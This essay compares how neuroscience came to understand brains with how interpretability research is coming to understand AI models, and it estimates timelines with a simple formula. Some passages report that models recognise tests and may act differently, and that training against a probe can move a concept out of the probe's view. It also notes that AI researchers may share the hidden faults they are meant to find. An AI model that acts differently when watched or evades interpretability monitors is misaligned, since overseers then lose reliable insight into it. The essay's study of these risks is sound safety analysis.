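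Getting from 1,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain would take about 26 doublings, which is 195 years at the original pace and 95 years if each doubling takes 3.6 years. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) guessed in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* that recording every neuron in a mouse could take anything from two decades to more than a century. By 2021, a microscope had filmed a million cells at once, about a tenth of a mouse's cortex, but such films are too slow to show exactly when each neuron fires.

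Understanding did not grow as fast as the number of neurons recorded. Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's spikes from the others recorded with it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so going from 100 to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 would. These recordings missed most of the relevant neurons, and the gains should level off once researchers can record nearly all of them.

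Better recordings also revealed neural activity that existing theories didn't cover. In one survey of about 30,000 mouse neurons, only 18 per cent of those in the main visual area responded to the striped patterns normally used to study vision. The activity of many neurons there tracked the animal's fidgeting. Urai and colleagues recall that researchers once hoped recording more of the right neurons would confirm the elegant models they already had.

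The larval zebrafish, which is transparent, provides the nearest thing to a test of complete access. In 2013 researchers filmed about 80 per cent of its 100,000 neurons at once. They found populations across the brain whose activity correlated with swimming, but nobody has since produced a full account of how the fish's brain works. Kording had predicted in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011) that new tools would shift the bottleneck from getting data to interpreting it. The zebrafish results suggest he was right, although films of the fish's neurons still lack the wiring, chemical signals and precise timing that a model's files would supply.

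### Where models are harder to study than brains

Findings from 1971 about the rat hippocampus still apply to rats, but AI companies replace their models within months. Some findings about one model may carry over to the next, because networks with different starting points, designs or training data often learn similar representations, and the similarity tends to grow as models improve. Simon and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism, but they note that the similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.

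Models may also behave differently when tested. Using a purpose-built probe, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests in 8 to 17 per cent of cases, according to Astral Codex Ten. Laboratory rats also behave somewhat differently from wild ones, but not because they have inferred what the experimenter wants to see.

Unlike a rat's brain, which doesn't reorganise itself around an electrode, a model can change during training in ways that make it harder to interpret. If developers use a probe to find a concept and then penalise the model for using that concept, the model may come to represent it in another direction, where the probe no longer detects it.

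Brains also have parts that do much the same job in the same place in every individual, such as the hippocampus and the substantia nigra, which helps control movement. Surgeons can use what they learned from one patient on the next, and findings in mice are a fair guide to where to look in people. Models have no such anatomy beyond the order of their layers, and retraining a network can put a function somewhere else. This matters less than it would in a brain, because researchers can search an entire model automatically.

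### An optimistic argument from the brain

In 2021, the AI researcher Quintin Pope used the comparison with neuroscience to argue for optimism. He asked readers to imagine that aliens give us AI agents, some as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person, that were built without regard for whether anyone could understand them. Researchers have a few decades to study the agents under severe restrictions, and most people would expect them to make little progress.

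In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed its behaviour. A decade later, Robert Heath reported similar results in people. Pope reasoned that evolution did not select for readable brains, so capable and readable designs must be fairly easy to find. Engineers who aim for readability should do better still.

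One objection is that brains had to survive blows to the head and parasites, so they are redundant enough that an electrode only needs to be in roughly the right place. Models face no such pressure in training, the objection goes, and may pack their computations much more tightly. Pope replied that developers often add random noise to a network during training, which disturbs it more often than blows to the head disturb a brain. He also thought that protection against parasites should make brains harder to control from outside.

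Pope's best example, Olds and Milner's work on rats, supports less than he needed. They could use electrical current to change what a rat wanted but couldn't say what the current meant to the rat, so they had reached the third level of understanding for only one coarse effect. Pope's optimism about that level has held up well in models, but success there gives little reason to expect a complete account. Someone who used the "reward centre" to predict everything a rat would do would often be wrong.

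Poor access delayed precise interventions much more than crude ones. Olds and Milner needed only an electrode to intervene in the brain, some sixty years before anyone could tag and replay a particular memory.

### When each level was reached

The dates below are for early clear examples, and other people might choose different ones.

| Level | Brains | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | 1971: place cells | 2014: neurons that detect objects in image networks |
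| Decoding from activity | 1993: a rat's position | By 2018: probes for intermediate layers |
| Changing by intervention | 2009: a fear erased; 2012: recall forced by light | 2018: trees removed from generated images; 2022: a fact rewritten |
| Reading content from structure alone | Not reached for any learned memory | 2021: part of an image network rebuilt by hand; not reached for a language model's facts |
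| An account complete enough to rule things out | Not reached | Not reached, except roughly for a network with 32 parameters |

Neuroscientists took 41 years to get from discovering place cells to forcing the recall of a memory. AI researchers took four or eight years to get from finding object detectors in neural networks to a comparable intervention, depending on whether the better match is changing the trees in a generated image or rewriting a fact in a language model.

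However, AI researchers could build on earlier work in neuroscience. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a linear probe is essentially a method that neuroscientists were already using on brain scans in 2006. Hu and colleagues describe how people who studied image networks followed the same progression as neuroscientists, from single selective neurons to populations and then to interventions. This took them a few years instead of several decades, partly because they could read how neuroscience had progressed.

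That help runs out at the levels neuroscientists have not reached.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple formula shows which assumptions matter most:

*T* = *T*₀ × [*a*/*s* + (1 − *a*)/*c*]

*T*₀ is the time neuroscientists took, and *T* is the estimate for models. Poor access accounts for a share *a* of *T*₀, and AI researchers get access *s* times faster. The rest of the time went into ideas, such as choosing the units, designing tests and interpreting results, and that work goes *c* times faster for models.

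Take *T*₀ as the 41 years from place cells to forced recall, and let *s* be 100. If *a* is 0.8 and *c* is 1, the bracket is 0.008 + 0.2 = 0.208, and *T* is 8.5 years. Other values give very different answers:

| Share due to access (*a*) | Speed-up in ideas (*c*) | Estimate (*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 8.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20.7 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.3 years |

The value of *s* is a guess, but it hardly affects the estimate. With *a* at 0.5 and *c* at 1, changing *s* from 100 to 10 raises the estimate to 22.6 years, and changing it to 1,000 lowers it to 20.5. Even instant access can save only the time people spent waiting for it, a limit computer engineers know as Amdahl's law.

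The value of *a* was probably high for these 41 years. Hebb proposed cell assemblies in 1949, but researchers could not make chosen neurons fire with light until 2005. Evidence from the zebrafish suggests that *a* is lower for a full explanation of a network.

The record of models is consistent with the formula but doesn't determine *a* and *c*. If eight years is the right figure for models, *a* could be 0.81 with *c* at 1, which would mean that access saved most of the time. But *a* could also be 0.23 with *c* at 4, which would mean that access saved much less and the ideas came faster, perhaps because neuroscientists had already had them.

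The difference becomes important at the fourth level, reading content from structure. Neuroscientists have been trying to get from wiring to function at least since the worm's map came out in 1986, and nobody has yet read a memory that way. *T*₀ is therefore at least 40 years, but could be 60 or 400, or the task could be impossible, so the formula gives only a lower bound. If there is nothing to borrow, *c* is 1, and the minimum is 8 years for *a* = 0.81 and 31 years for *a* = 0.23. Counted from 2020, when Olah's group published *Zoom In*, the earliest dates would be 2028 and 2051.

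Even these bounds assume that *a*, the share of the delay due to limited access, is the same as before, and nobody can know that share until the delay ends. If neuroscientists complete a map of a mouse's brain in 2045 and read a memory from it the next year, nearly all the delay will have been due to access. If they instead spend another century trying to understand the map, access will account for very little of the delay. Researchers had all the data on Pythia and still failed to explain how it looks up athletes' sports, which is weak evidence for a lower *a*.

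For the fifth level, *T*₀ has no sensible starting date, so the formula is no use.

### Letting AI do the research

The estimate depends heavily on *c*, which could change quickly if AI systems take over much of the work. They already do some of it, such as describing neurons and searching models for hidden objectives. Agents are especially useful for tasks that a person could do, but not a million times, so they partly restore the advantage Olah had when there were only 1,000 neurons to examine.

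AI models have been less impressive at work that needs judgement, such as telling which of several similar features would change an answer. Newer models may well do better, and this skill could improve suddenly.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that human theories are pointless because AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and they expect experts to remain involved for some time. That guess about AI progress could be wrong. Their other reply, which doesn't depend on the guess, is that people need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI systems.

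An AI might also predict a network's behaviour without explaining it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a model on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but when the researchers used it to work out the forces between the planets, its answers were nonsense and implied different laws of gravity for different sets of data. A tool that described activations equally well could be very useful as a monitor, but its developers might not know when it would fail.

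So people will probably want to check what AI researchers find, and checking takes time. Suppose that half of the 41 years was due to access, that people spent another tenth on checking and absorbing results, and that the remaining 40 per cent went into work that AI can do 20 times faster. With *s* still at 100, the estimate is

41 × (0.005 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 5.1 years

If people trusted the AI's results without checking them, the same formula would give about one year. Most of the difference is time spent verifying the explanations, and skipping that step is riskiest if the AI doing the research might share the faults developers are looking for.
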